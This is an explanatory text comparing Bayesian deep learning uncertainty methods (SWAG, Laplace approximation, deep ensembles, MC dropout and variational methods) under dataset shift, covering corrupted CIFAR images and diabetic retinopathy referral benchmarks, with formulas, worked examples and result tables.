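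## SWAG, Laplace and ensembles on corrupted images at equal cost

Between 2019 and 2021, other researchers compared ensembles with SWAG and the Laplace approximation, which were missing from the Google study, and some tried to equalise the computing resources each method used. Whether two methods use equal resources depends on which resource is measured, because a method can need little compute to train but many passes through the network for each prediction. Most of these researchers were testing methods they had invented or released as software, so they had more reason to tune those than the alternatives.

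### How SWAG turns snapshots into a Gaussian

Call the weights at which SWAG starts $\theta_0$ and the snapshots it takes as training continues $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$. Their average, $\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}$, is the mean of the Gaussian and also a usable network in its own right, which an older method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), uses for its predictions. Maddox and colleagues build the covariance from two matrices:

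$$\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}=\mathrm{diag}\big(\overline{\theta^2}-\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}^2\big),\qquad \Sigma_{\mathrm{low}}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=T-K+1}^{T} d_i d_i^{\top},\qquad d_i=\theta_i-\bar\theta_i$$

Here $\overline{\theta^2}$ is the average of the squared weights, and $\bar\theta_i$ is the running average at the time of snapshot $i$, since the final average does not exist yet. To draw a network, they compute

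$$\theta=\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,[d_{T-K+1},\dots,d_T]\,z_2$$

where $z_1$ holds one standard Gaussian number for each weight and $z_2$ holds only $K$ numbers. The $z_1$ term moves every weight independently. The $z_2$ term moves all the weights together, along directions in which training moved them. Nobody has to store the full covariance matrix.

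A network with two weights shows what the low-rank part adds. Suppose the snapshots are $(1,3)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,1)$, so the weights move in opposite directions and always sum to 4. The mean is $(2,2)$, and the diagonal part gives each weight a variance of 0.667. The stored deviations are $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(1,-1)$. Combining both parts gives each weight a variance of 0.958 and the pair a covariance of $-0.625$. Samples then vary much more in the difference between the weights (variance 3.17) than in their sum (0.667). With the diagonal part alone, both variances would be 1.33, and many samples would fall away from the line the weights followed during training.

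The factor of one half is there because both matrices already contain the variance of each weight. The Gaussian's overall width depends on the learning rate, since a higher rate makes the weights move over a wider range. An existing theory predicts the learning rate at which this width would match the posterior's, but the rate Maddox and colleagues calculated from it was about ten times too large to use. They also found that the theory's assumptions fail for deep networks. SWAG's width is therefore partly a tuning choice, and they expect it to be too narrow in most directions that training did not explore.

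### SWAG on familiar and shifted images

Maddox and colleagues tested SWAG with $K=20$ and 30 samples per prediction. They compared it with a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation and SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics), among other methods. SGLD adds noise to the training steps to approximately sample weights from the posterior. To test the methods on shifted data, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10, a set of photographs from a different source with nearly the same classes. The table gives their results for a WideResNet-28x10, which is much larger than the ResNet-20 in the Google study.

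| Method | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | STL-10 NLL | STL-10 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 0.017 | 1.131 | 0.156 |
| SWA | 0.108 | 0.009 | 1.005 | 0.141 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.106 | 0.008 | 0.971 | 0.137 |
| SWA with MC dropout | 0.109 | 0.009 | 0.991 | 0.142 |
| SWAG | 0.112 | 0.009 | 0.871 | 0.102 |
| Laplace | 0.121 | 0.006 | not tested | not tested |
| SGLD | 0.129 | 0.019 | not tested | not tested |

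On ordinary test images, SWAG has a slightly higher (worse) NLL than plain SWA, but this is the network on which SWAG compares least favorably. Across three networks and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), SWAG had the lowest NLL of these methods in four of the six combinations. Its ECE was lower than Laplace's in three combinations and higher in the other three.

The comparison with Laplace also mixes the effect of sampling weights with the effect of where the samples are centred. Laplace's accuracy is almost the same as the ordinary network's, which suggests that Maddox and colleagues centred it on ordinary weights, while SWAG is centred on the better SWA average. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the NLL was 0.796 for the ordinary network, 0.668 for SWA and 0.608 for SWAG. About two thirds of SWAG's improvement over the ordinary network therefore came from averaging the weights, before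 any sampling.

SWAG's advantage is clearer under shift. It had the best NLL and ECE on STL-10 for all three networks, and about half or more of its improvement in NLL over the single network came from sampling. Accuracy barely differed between methods (from 76.8% to 77.5% for the WideResNet), so SWAG did better because its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. It was still badly overconfident, with an ECE more than ten times its value on CIFAR-10. Part of that error was unavoidable because STL-10 includes monkeys, which CIFAR-10 does not, so every method misclassified them, and they make up roughly a tenth of the images. The experiment therefore combines covariate shift with an unknown class.

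When the team instead trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested on all ten, SWAG separated familiar from unfamiliar classes only slightly better than the single network did. Their measure of the distance between the entropies for familiar and unfamiliar classes was 3.31 for SWAG, 3.14 for the single network and 3.04 for MC dropout.

They compared SWAG with deep ensembles only on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, using a PreResNet-164:

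| Method | Training runs | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 1 | 0.660 |
| Deep ensemble of 3 | 3 | 0.692 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5 | 0.648 |
| Ensemble of 3 SWAG models | 3 | 0.618 |

SWAG did very well for the amount of training it required, but it needed 30 passes to make a prediction, while the larger deep ensemble needed five. Maddox and colleagues recommend SWAG when training time is scarce and prediction time is not. They acknowledge that deep ensembles often do somewhat better if the user has the resources for them.

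### MultiSWAG on corrupted CIFAR-10

The good result for three combined SWAG models led to a larger test. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020), who had both helped to invent SWAG, named the combination MultiSWAG and compared it with deep ensembles on corrupted images. Like some other researchers, they interpreted an ensemble as a Bayesian model average, and they argued that it often approximates that average more accurately than methods labelled Bayesian do. In a small regression problem, they used 200 chains of HMC as a near-exact reference. Adding models to an ensemble brought it closer to this reference, but drawing more samples from MFVI made almost no difference.

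For the corrupted images they largely followed the Google protocol, with a small PreResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, but they left out frost because of a technical problem. Besides MultiSWAG, they tested MultiSWA, which averages the predictions of several SWA networks without sampling around them. Their largest comparison used these resources:

| | Deep ensemble | MultiSWA | MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
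| Training runs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Networks sampled from each run | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Passes for each prediction | 10 | 10 | 200 |

MultiSWAG takes the same amount of compute to train as a deep ensemble, because SWAG collects its snapshots within the same number of passes through the data. It takes more compute at prediction time and much more storage, so the claim that it adds no significant overhead is true only of training.

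MultiSWAG and MultiSWA had a lower NLL than deep ensembles at every severity of Gaussian blur when there were few training runs. At high severity, MultiSWAG's NLL was still much lower even with many runs. The pattern was similar for most other corruptions, and with ten runs MultiSWAG also had the lowest ECE under strong corruption. Wilson and Izmailov present these results as plots and note that the differences are hard to see in the plot that summarises all the corruptions.

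An extension of the earlier formula for the Brier score helps to explain the pattern. Let $B$ be the expected squared distance between one basin's average prediction and the average over all basins, and let $W$ be the expected squared distance between a sampled network's prediction and its own basin's average. With $M$ runs and $S$ samples from each, the part of the expected Brier score that further averaging could remove is

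$$\frac1M\Big(B+\frac{W}{S}\Big).$$

If each member of a deep ensemble resembles one random draw from its basin, then $S=1$. Drawing $S$ samples from each basin instead lowers the score by $\frac{W}{M}\big(1-\frac1S\big)$, which is 95% of $W/M$ when $S=20$. The reduction is ten times as large for one run as for ten. It should also grow with corruption if nearby weight settings disagree more on damaged images, because that disagreement increases $W$.

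The same formula predicts that the benefit disappears as the number of runs grows, which does not fit MultiSWAG's lasting lead at high severity. MultiSWA beat deep ensembles with the same number of runs and passes, so better-placed members must account for some of the improvement. Earlier work on SWA argued that ordinary training stops near the edge of a region of good weights, while the average lies closer to the centre and is less affected by differences between training and test data. MultiSWA is the fairest comparison with a deep ensemble here, and a user limited to ten passes per prediction would get some of the improvement from it.

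The experiment covers one small network and one dataset. Later work tested MultiSWAG on natural shifts and compared its predictions with those of HMC on images.

### Laplace at almost no extra cost

At the other end of the compute range, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) argued in *Laplace Redux* that researchers had neglected the Laplace approximation because they wrongly thought it computationally demanding, difficult and inaccurate. They released a software library for it and compared many variants. Their default is a last-layer method with a Kronecker-factored curvature matrix. *laplax* (2025) offers similar software for networks written in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing.

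The default avoids repeated sampling because the outputs depend linearly on the last layer's weights. A Gaussian over those weights therefore gives a Gaussian over the outputs. In the two-class case, if the gap between the two outputs has mean $m$ and variance $v$ for a given input, a standard approximation to the averaged probability is

$$p\approx\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\big)}.$$

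The square root acts like a temperature that varies by input. For a gap of 2.94, a single network has a confidence of 95%. Laplace lowers it to 86% if $v=4$ and to 73% if $v=20$. But $v$ depends on the fixed earlier layers, so it can stay small when those layers give a corrupted image features similar to those of familiar images.

Daxberger and colleagues tested two versions of the Laplace approximation on rotated MNIST digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. One was the default. The other, LA*, uses a full curvature matrix for the last layer, and they picked it because it had been the most robust to shift in their preliminary tests. They compared both with a single network, a deep ensemble, MFVI, SWAG and a stochastic-gradient version of HMC that needs much less computation than full HMC but is less exact. For these competitors they used the settings recommended in the original papers, so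 LA* had the advantage of being chosen partly for its performance on unfamiliar data.

On ordinary test data, the default had the lowest ECE and kept the single network's accuracy. As rotation or corruption increased, all the Bayesian methods clearly beat the single network on NLL and ECE, the default was competitive with the ensemble, and LA* did best. It paid for this with slightly worse calibration on ordinary data. The team plotted these results as curves of NLL and ECE against the strength of the shift. Their tabulated figures concern a different test, in which the networks classified images from other datasets:

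| Method | Mean confidence, MNIST | Mean confidence, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 75.0% | 76.1% | 96.5% | 92.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 65.7% | 65.4% | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| MFVI | 73.2% | 58.8% | 95.8% | 88.7% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 69.2% | 69.4% | 96.1% | 90.6% |
| SWAG | 75.8% | 68.1% | 96.5% | 91.3% |
| Laplace, default | 67.5% | 69.0% | 96.2% | 92.2% |
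| Laplace, LA* | 56.1% | 55.7% | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The column headings name the training set. Confidence on these unfamiliar images should be low, and AUROC should be high. AUROC is the probability that a method is more confident about a randomly chosen familiar image than about a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so lowering every confidence by the same amount does not change it.

LA* looks best by a wide margin on mean confidence, but its AUROC is almost level with the single network's, and the ensemble has the highest AUROC on both datasets. LA* lowered confidence a great deal but barely improved the network's ability to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Daxberger and colleagues conclude that both versions of Laplace beat MFVI, stochastic-gradient HMC and SWAG, but SWAG's AUROC on MNIST is no worse than theirs. The corruption curves call for the same caution, because any method that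 lowers an overconfident network's confidence tends to look better on ECE, and often on NLL.

The case for Laplace is much stronger on computing time. It took nearly the same time to train and predict as the single network, while the ensemble, MFVI and stochastic-gradient HMC took between two and five times as long. SWAG took almost twice as long to train, because its training time included sampling networks and updating their batch normalisation statistics. It took more than ten times as long to predict with 30 samples. None of these other methods was as fast as Laplace, so even roughly matching an ensemble would be a good result for Laplace.

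### Comparing likelihoods after temperature scaling

All these comparisons rely on NLL, and a method can score better on NLL merely because its level of confidence is suitable. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should compare likelihoods only after fitting the best temperature for each method. Otherwise they may credit a complicated method with an improvement that tuning the temperature alone could have achieved.

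The two-class model from earlier, for example, is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident, so its NLL is 0.470. A competitor that is right 88% of the time and always 88% confident appears better, with an NLL of 0.367. Temperature scaling leaves the competitor's NLL unchanged, because its confidence already matches its accuracy, but lowers the first model's to 0.325, so the more accurate model now has the lower NLL.

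Ashukha and colleagues estimated the temperature-scaled likelihood by splitting the test set in half at random, fitting the temperature on one half and scoring the other, then swapping the halves. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling nearly removed the difference between a single network and MC dropout, MFVI or Laplace for three of the four network designs. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles moved into first place for two designs when every method used its best temperature.

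This casts some doubt on the table in which one SWAG model beat a deep ensemble of three. The ensemble was more accurate (82.1% against 79.9%) but had the worse NLL, as one would expect if its confidence was poorly scaled. Scaling both could well have put the ensemble ahead. Dmitry Vetrov is an author of both the SWAG paper and the *Pitfalls* paper, so the later paper's less favorable view of SWAG cannot be attributed to rivalry.

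The argument is harder to apply to corrupted images. Ashukha and colleagues deliberately tested only data like the training set, where a user can fit the right temperature. The Google study showed that this temperature is no longer right under shift. A practical test would fit each method's temperature on clean validation data and then score the method on corrupted images. Wilson and Izmailov describe no such step for MultiSWAG. Some of its lead at high severity may therefore come from lower overall confidence, which an ensemble could partly match by adjusting its temperature. Some may also come from its models disagreeing more on images they are likely to get wrong, an effect that a temperature could not reproduce.

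### Measuring a method in separately trained networks

Differences in likelihood are also hard to interpret. Few people could say whether an improvement of 0.02 is worth having, and the answer varies with the dataset. Ashukha and colleagues therefore proposed the deep ensemble equivalent, the number of separately trained networks that would achieve the same score. If $\mathrm{CLL}$ is the log-likelihood at the best temperature, the equivalent of method $m$ with $k$ samples is

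$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k)=\min\big\{\,l\ge1:\ \mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{ensemble}}(l)\ge\mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\big\},$$

with straight lines filling in the values between whole numbers of networks. The SWAG figures for CIFAR-100 allow a rough calculation, though without the temperature scaling that the definition demands. SWAG's NLL of 0.6595 lies between 0.6922 for three networks and 0.6478 for five. It is 74% of the way from one to the other, so SWAG with 30 samples was worth about 4.5 networks. If scaling helped the ensembles more than SWAG, the proper figure would be lower.

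To measure the deep ensemble equivalent, Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 networks for each of four designs on both CIFAR datasets and 50 for ImageNet. MC dropout, MFVI and Laplace had the lowest equivalents, and SWAG was clearly better. On CIFAR, the best alternatives to deep ensembles were snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD, which both visit several basins in one long training run. Most methods needed dozens of samples to match a handful of separately trained networks.

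One of their results shows both the measure's appeal and its weakness. A snapshot ensemble repeatedly raises the learning rate, lowers it almost to zero and saves the network at the end of each cycle. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the measure rated about 70 snapshots as equivalent to an ensemble of 100 networks. At 40 passes through the data per cycle, the snapshots required about 2,800 passes, compared with 30,000 for 100 networks trained for 300 passes each. The snapshots therefore seem to need less computation for both training and prediction.

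That result is suspicious, because snapshots from one run should be more alike than networks from separate runs. Ashukha and colleagues suggest that their separately trained networks had not trained long enough or had used a poor learning-rate schedule. Either problem would make the measure less reliable, because it uses an ensemble of those networks as its reference.

The top of the scale also exaggerates small differences. If the benefit of averaging follows the $1/M$ rule that holds for the Brier score, a method that achieves a fraction $f$ of the benefit of an infinite ensemble has an equivalent of $1/(1-f)$. Equivalents of 10 and 100 then correspond to 90% and 99% of that benefit.

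On average, methods that collect snapshots from one run matched deep ensembles on CIFAR with a fifth to a half of the training, but they could need up to 25 times as much computation for each prediction. Which method needs less computation overall therefore depends on how many predictions the user will make.

Ashukha and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which averages one network's predictions over several randomly cropped and flipped copies of an image. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, after temperature scaling, this came close to a deep ensemble with the same number of passes, and it needed only one training run. Neither Wilson and Izmailov nor Daxberger and colleagues compared their methods with it on corrupted images.

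## Diabetic retinopathy screening with new countries and severities

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, lets researchers evaluate uncertainty estimates by counting misdiagnosed patients, which is easier to interpret than a difference in log-likelihood. A network estimates the probability of disease from a photograph of the retina. The clinic accepts the diagnosis if the network's uncertainty is low and otherwise refers the patient to a doctor, so uncertainty estimates are useful if they are high for the cases that the network would get wrong. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) showed in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* that referral based on MC dropout could improve diagnoses. Two later benchmarks tested whether this still works on shifted data.

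### Referral curves

Suppose the clinic refers a share $\tau$ of its patients, starting with those about whom the network is least certain. Let $A(\tau)$ be the network's accuracy on the patients who remain. The referral curve plots $A$ against $\tau$, and the area under it,

$$\int_0^1 A(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

is the average accuracy over all referral rates. Random referral gives a flat curve. Both benchmarks measure uncertainty by entropy, so the clinic first refers the patients whose probability of disease is closest to 50%.

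Here are ten invented patients in the order the clinic would refer them. The network diagnoses disease when the probability is above 50%.

| Patient | Probability of disease | True state | Network's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | diseased | wrong |
| 2 | 0.55 | healthy | wrong |
| 3 | 0.60 | diseased | right |
| 4 | 0.31 | healthy | right |
| 5 | 0.70 | diseased | right |
| 6 | 0.10 | healthy | right |
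| 7 | 0.05 | healthy | right |
| 8 | 0.04 | diseased | wrong |
| 9 | 0.03 | healthy | right |
| 10 | 0.02 | healthy | right |

Without referral, the network classifies seven of the ten patients correctly. If the clinic refers the first five, the network classifies four of the other five correctly, so $A(0.5)$ is 80%. The curve rises to 87.5% with two referrals, then falls to 66.7% with seven because the network misclassifies patient 8 with high confidence. It reaches 100% once the clinic refers that patient too. Averaging the accuracy over zero to nine referrals gives an area of 0.826.

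Researchers also plot the curve with AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher probability of disease than a randomly chosen healthy one. In the example, referring five patients lowers AUC from 79% to 50% even though accuracy rises. The only diseased patient left is the one the network missed, so AUC depends entirely on how that patient ranks against the healthy ones, while the miss lowers accuracy by only one diagnosis in five.

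Neither curve fully reflects a clinic's interests. Accuracy gives the same weight to a missed disease and a false alarm, and the area under the curve gives the same weight to referral rates of 10% and 90%.

### The first benchmark, with a small network

In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), Filos, Farquhar and colleagues took their training data from a Kaggle competition with 35,126 training photographs. Specialists had graded each one from 0 (no disease) to 4 (proliferative disease). The network had to detect grade 2 or above, which made up about a fifth of the photographs. For shifted data, the team used APTOS, a collection from India taken with different equipment and from a different population.

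Every method used a small convolutional network with about 2.5 million parameters, and the team trained nine networks per method. They narrowed the MFVI network to offset its extra parameters. The single network and MC dropout shared the same trained weights and differed only in that MC dropout averaged 100 predictions with units switched off, so comparing them isolates the effect of sampling.

| Accuracy (%) | Kaggle, none referred | Kaggle, half referred | APTOS, none referred | APTOS, half referred |
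|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 84.2 ± 0.6 | 86.1 ± 0.6 | 76.5 ± 1.2 | 77.5 ± 1.2 |
| MC dropout | 84.5 ± 0.9 | 91.3 ± 0.7 | 78.6 ± 1.7 | 84.1 ± 1.5 |
| MFVI | 84.3 ± 0.7 | 88.1 ± 1.1 | 77.2 ± 0.1 | 81.1 ± 0.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 ± 0.7 | 89.9 ± 0.9 | 78.8 ± 0.5 | 84.3 ± 0.7 |
| Ensemble of MC dropout networks | 85.3 ± 1.0 | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 1.4 | 87.1 ± 1.3 |

The methods performed about equally well before referral, so the differences afterwards came mostly from how well each method's uncertainty estimates picked out its mistakes. The ensemble of dropout networks did best on both datasets. MFVI did worse than the other uncertainty methods, although it had ranked well on the small tabular datasets that Bayesian researchers often used. But the networks were weak. On the Kaggle test images, they were only three or four percentage points more accurate than calling every patient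 healthy, which would have been right about 81% of the time.

### A larger benchmark with two shifts

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended this work with more methods and a much larger network, a ResNet-50. NeurIPS published the benchmark in 2021, and its code is part of Uncertainty Baselines, a shared suite. Band, Rudner and colleagues call the Kaggle photographs EyePACS, after their source, a mostly American screening collection.

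| | Training images | Familiar test images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country shift | 35,126 from EyePACS | 42,670 from EyePACS | 2,929 from APTOS |
| Severity shift | 33,545 from EyePACS, grades 0–2 | 40,727 from EyePACS, grades 0–2 | 3,524 from EyePACS, grades 3–4 |

The severity shift simulates a clinic whose training data contain no advanced disease. Every shifted image in that task shows disease, so accuracy on these images is the share of diseased eyes that the network detects.

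Besides the single network, MC dropout, MFVI and deep ensembles, the team tested three other variational methods:

- Radial MFVI changes how MFVI draws its noise, so that sampled weights stay closer to their means.
- Function-space variational inference (FSVI) places the prior on the network's outputs instead of its weights. In this benchmark it is a last-layer method.
- The rank-1 method trains ordinary weight matrices and multiplies each one by a few random factors.

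They also built ensembles of each Bayesian method, because earlier papers had often compared a deep ensemble with a single Bayesian network. All ensembles had three members. Each Bayesian network supplied five samples, so a Bayesian ensemble made 15 predictions per image, while a deep ensemble made three.

For each method and task, the team tried at least 32 settings, chose the one with the highest AUC on familiar validation images and retrained it with six random seeds. They then formed six ensembles per method, each from three of those six networks. Most pairs of these ensembles share members, so the spreads for ensembles are probably too small. The spreads are approximate in any case, since different tables in the paper give the spread of the single network's accuracy on severe disease as 2.5, 2.3 or 1.9 points.

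### Photographs from another country

On in-distribution EyePACS images, the ensemble of dropout networks had the highest accuracy and AUC at every referral rate in the main table, but the methods ranked quite differently on APTOS.

| APTOS | Accuracy (%), none referred | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred | AUC (%), none referred | AUC, 50% referred | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
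| Single network | 86.2 ± 0.6 | 87.6 ± 1.5 | 85.4 ± 1.2 | 92.2 ± 0.2 | 80.1 ± 3.6 | 0.13 |
| MC dropout | 86.8 ± 0.2 | 88.1 ± 0.2 | 88.2 ± 0.4 | 94.0 ± 0.2 | 87.4 ± 0.3 | 0.09 |
| MFVI | 84.1 ± 0.3 | 92.1 ± 0.5 | 92.7 ± 0.5 | 91.4 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Radial MFVI | 71.8 ± 4.6 | 81.5 ± 2.7 | 85.9 ± 1.0 | 90.7 ± 0.7 | 82.0 ± 2.5 | 0.14 |
| FSVI | 87.6 ± 0.5 | 90.7 ± 0.7 | 89.8 ± 0.3 | 94.1 ± 0.1 | 90.6 ± 0.9 | 0.08 |
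| Rank-1 | 86.2 ± 0.5 | 91.4 ± 1.1 | 89.5 ± 1.5 | 92.5 ± 0.2 | 90.1 ± 2.5 | 0.11 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.5 ± 0.1 | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 90.1 ± 1.2 | 94.2 ± 0.2 | 91.2 ± 1.9 | 0.08 |
| MC dropout ensemble | 87.6 ± 0.1 | 88.0 ± 0.2 | 87.7 ± 0.2 | 94.1 ± 0.1 | 86.8 ± 0.2 | 0.09 |
| MFVI ensemble | 87.0 ± 0.2 | 93.7 ± 0.3 | 94.0 ± 0.3 | 93.2 ± 0.1 | 94.9 ± 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Radial MFVI ensemble | 69.0 ± 1.9 | 79.8 ± 0.9 | 86.7 ± 0.2 | 91.8 ± 0.1 | 78.6 ± 0.6 | 0.10 |
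| FSVI ensemble | 88.9 ± 0.2 | 91.1 ± 0.6 | 89.8 ± 0.2 | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 90.7 ± 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 88.3 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.3 | 93.8 ± 0.3 | 94.1 ± 0.2 | 94.9 ± 0.4 | 0.06 |

The FSVI ensemble is the most accurate when the clinic refers no patients. When it refers half of them, the MFVI and rank-1 ensembles are the most accurate, with no clear difference between them, and the deep ensemble is about one percentage point behind. The MFVI and rank-1 ensembles also have the largest areas under the accuracy curve, at 92.4% and 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for the deep ensemble. The radial MFVI ensemble has the lowest accuracy of all twelve methods but would rank second by NLL, because it makes fewer very confident mistakes.

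On APTOS, the dropout ensemble's uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying its errors. The half of the patients it was least sure about contained only 52% of its errors, compared with about 87% on EyePACS, and random referral would have caught 50%. Referring the half that the deep ensemble was least sure about still caught about 70% of its errors on APTOS.

Part of the explanation is that most methods did not give higher uncertainty for the Indian photographs. Band and colleagues tested how well entropy separates APTOS images from EyePACS images. For ten of the twelve methods it did worse than chance, which means that their uncertainty tended to be lower on the APTOS images. The other two, MFVI and its ensemble, were barely above chance, at 51% and 52%.

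Under the country shift, AUC on the remaining patients falls for nine of the twelve methods at 50% referral, and for the single network it drops to 55.4% at 70% referral. Band and colleagues conclude from this decline that most methods fail under the shift and that referral is then no better than random. But accuracy at 50% referral is higher than without referral for every method, and for most by several points. AUC also falls for nine of the twelve methods on the familiar images of the severity task, where accuracy rises for all of them. A falling AUC is therefore a sign of confident mistakes in the rarer class, as with patient 8, but it isn't good evidence that shift has ruined the uncertainty estimates.

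As referral increases from 50% to 70%, accuracy drops for six methods, including the deep ensemble, and the single network ends up less accurate than without referral. A clinic using one of these methods would get less reliable automatic diagnoses if it referred more patients in this range to be safe.

When the team resampled APTOS, the Indian dataset, to match the mix of grades in EyePACS, referral improved slightly but the ranking of the methods barely changed. The different mix of grades in India therefore does not explain these results.

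### Severe disease absent from training

| Grades 3–4 | Detected (%), none referred | Detected, 50% referred | Detected, 70% referred | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.4 ± 2.5 | 93.2 ± 3.3 | 98.6 ± 1.4 | 0.23 |
| MC dropout | 86.4 ± 1.6 | 99.5 ± 0.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 0.06 |
| MFVI | 71.5 ± 3.0 | 86.7 ± 4.0 | 94.1 ± 2.6 | 0.19 |
| Radial MFVI | 52.0 ± 9.9 | 59.3 ± 13.9 | 63.9 ± 14.3 | 0.23 |
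| FSVI | 68.6 ± 1.2 | 88.5 ± 1.3 | 99.6 ± 0.3 | 0.23 |
| Rank-1 | 67.5 ± 4.5 | 82.6 ± 5.5 | 92.7 ± 2.9 | 0.22 |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5 ± 1.6 | 89.8 ± 1.3 | 97.0 ± 0.9 | 0.15 |
| MC dropout ensemble | 87.4 ± 0.3 | 99.4 ± 0.1 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 0.03 |
| MFVI ensemble | 73.5 ± 1.6 | 87.4 ± 0.9 | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Radial MFVI ensemble | 54.4 ± 6.1 | 58.0 ± 9.8 | 60.6 ± 10.7 | 0.15 |
| FSVI ensemble | 69.3 ± 0.3 | 86.3 ± 0.6 | 99.4 ± 0.2 | 0.19 |
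| Rank-1 ensemble | 69.7 ± 2.4 | 81.6 ± 2.1 | 92.0 ± 1.7 | 0.12 |

MC dropout performs best here by a clear margin, with or without ensembling, although it was almost useless for referral in India. Every method's average curve rises. The deep ensemble is no better than the single network at detecting severe disease, and it is slightly worse after referral, though the difference is within the spread over seeds.

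A network can score well on this test by diagnosing disease readily. In a separate experiment, the team smoothed the photographs less before training MC dropout. Detection of severe disease rose from 86.4% to 93.5%, but accuracy on the familiar images fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. MC dropout's lead could come partly from diagnosing disease more readily, although it was also the most accurate method on familiar images.

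Ensembling a Bayesian method improved its calibration more reliably than its accuracy at 50% referral. Across both shifts, ECE fell in all but one case, where it stayed the same. On APTOS, ensembling raised accuracy at 50% referral by 1.6 points for MFVI and 2.1 for rank-1, but did not improve it for MC dropout. Under the severity shift, this accuracy fell slightly for four of the five Bayesian methods. Seligmann and colleagues later tested such ensembles on other natural shifts.

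### Good ranking with poor calibration

MFVI and the single network both have an ECE of 0.13 on APTOS, but referring half the patients raises accuracy by 8 points for MFVI and by 1.4 for the single network. The gains can differ because referral depends only on how patients are ranked by uncertainty, while ECE depends on the predicted probabilities.

Suppose a network is 99% confident in its diagnoses for half its patients, and 90% of those diagnoses are correct. For the other half, it is 90% confident and 60% are correct. The network is overconfident about every patient, with an ECE of 0.195, but referring the less confident half still raises accuracy from 75% to 90%. A network that is 75% confident about every patient and correct for 75% of them has an ECE of zero, but the clinic can't use its confidence to choose whom to refer.

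Temperature scaling cannot improve referral in a two-class task, because it moves every probability towards or away from 50% without changing which patients are closest to 50%. It can halve a network's ECE and leave the referral curve unchanged.

The gap is wider under the severity shift. The single network, FSVI and radial MFVI all have an ECE of 0.23, but at 70% referral the single network detects 98.6% of the remaining cases, FSVI 99.6% and radial MFVI 63.9%. The ECE can be misleading here because the test set contains only diseased eyes. If a perfectly calibrated network gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of disease, 30% of them are diseased. On a test set that keeps only those 30%, the network is 70% confident that they are healthy and always wrong.

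### Tuning, preprocessing and a reversed ranking

Both benchmarks used the same American photographs for training and the same Indian collection for testing, yet their rankings are nearly reversed. The dropout ensemble was best in the 2019 comparison but gained almost nothing from referral in the later one. MFVI ranked last among the uncertainty methods in 2019, but in the later study it was the basis of one of the best ensembles. The later study changed the network, the image processing and the number of samples. It also modified MFVI by setting the prior's mean to the trained mean, so that the prior constrained only the width of each Gaussian. No experiment tests the effects of these changes separately.

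Band and colleagues show that two such choices matter a lot. Smoothing the photographs a little less raised the deep ensemble's AUC on APTOS at 70% referral from 67.4% to 82.2%, an increase larger than most differences between methods.

They repeated the tuning with 733 labelled APTOS images, which they used only to choose settings. This time they picked the settings with the largest area under the accuracy curve on an equal mixture of familiar and shifted images.

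| Area under the accuracy curve on APTOS (%) | Tuned on EyePACS only | Tuned on both |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 91.0 ± 0.7 | 90.7 ± 0.8 |
| MC dropout ensemble | 89.0 ± 0.2 | 91.1 ± 0.4 |
| MFVI ensemble | 92.4 ± 0.2 | 93.7 ± 0.9 |
| Radial MFVI ensemble | 80.8 ± 0.9 | 94.6 ± 0.4 |
| FSVI ensemble | 90.9 ± 0.1 | 94.3 ± 0.5 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 92.8 ± 0.2 | 90.9 ± 0.3 |

The radial MFVI ensemble moved from last place to first. With its original settings, it had a good AUC but an accuracy of only 74% on EyePACS, lower than labelling every patient healthy would give. AUC does not depend on where the probabilities lie relative to the 50% threshold, so a search that maximises AUC can select a network with poor accuracy. A few hundred labelled images from the new country can matter more than the choice of method, so a ranking of methods means little unless the researchers say whether they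 had such images.

### Later retinal studies

Band et al. report that Dustin Tran, a co-author of the benchmark, and several colleagues have since added pretrained Vision Transformers to its code. Recent studies still use referral but often don't test under dataset shift. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tests a variational network on pooled data from EyePACS, APTOS and a third collection, which removes the contrast between countries.

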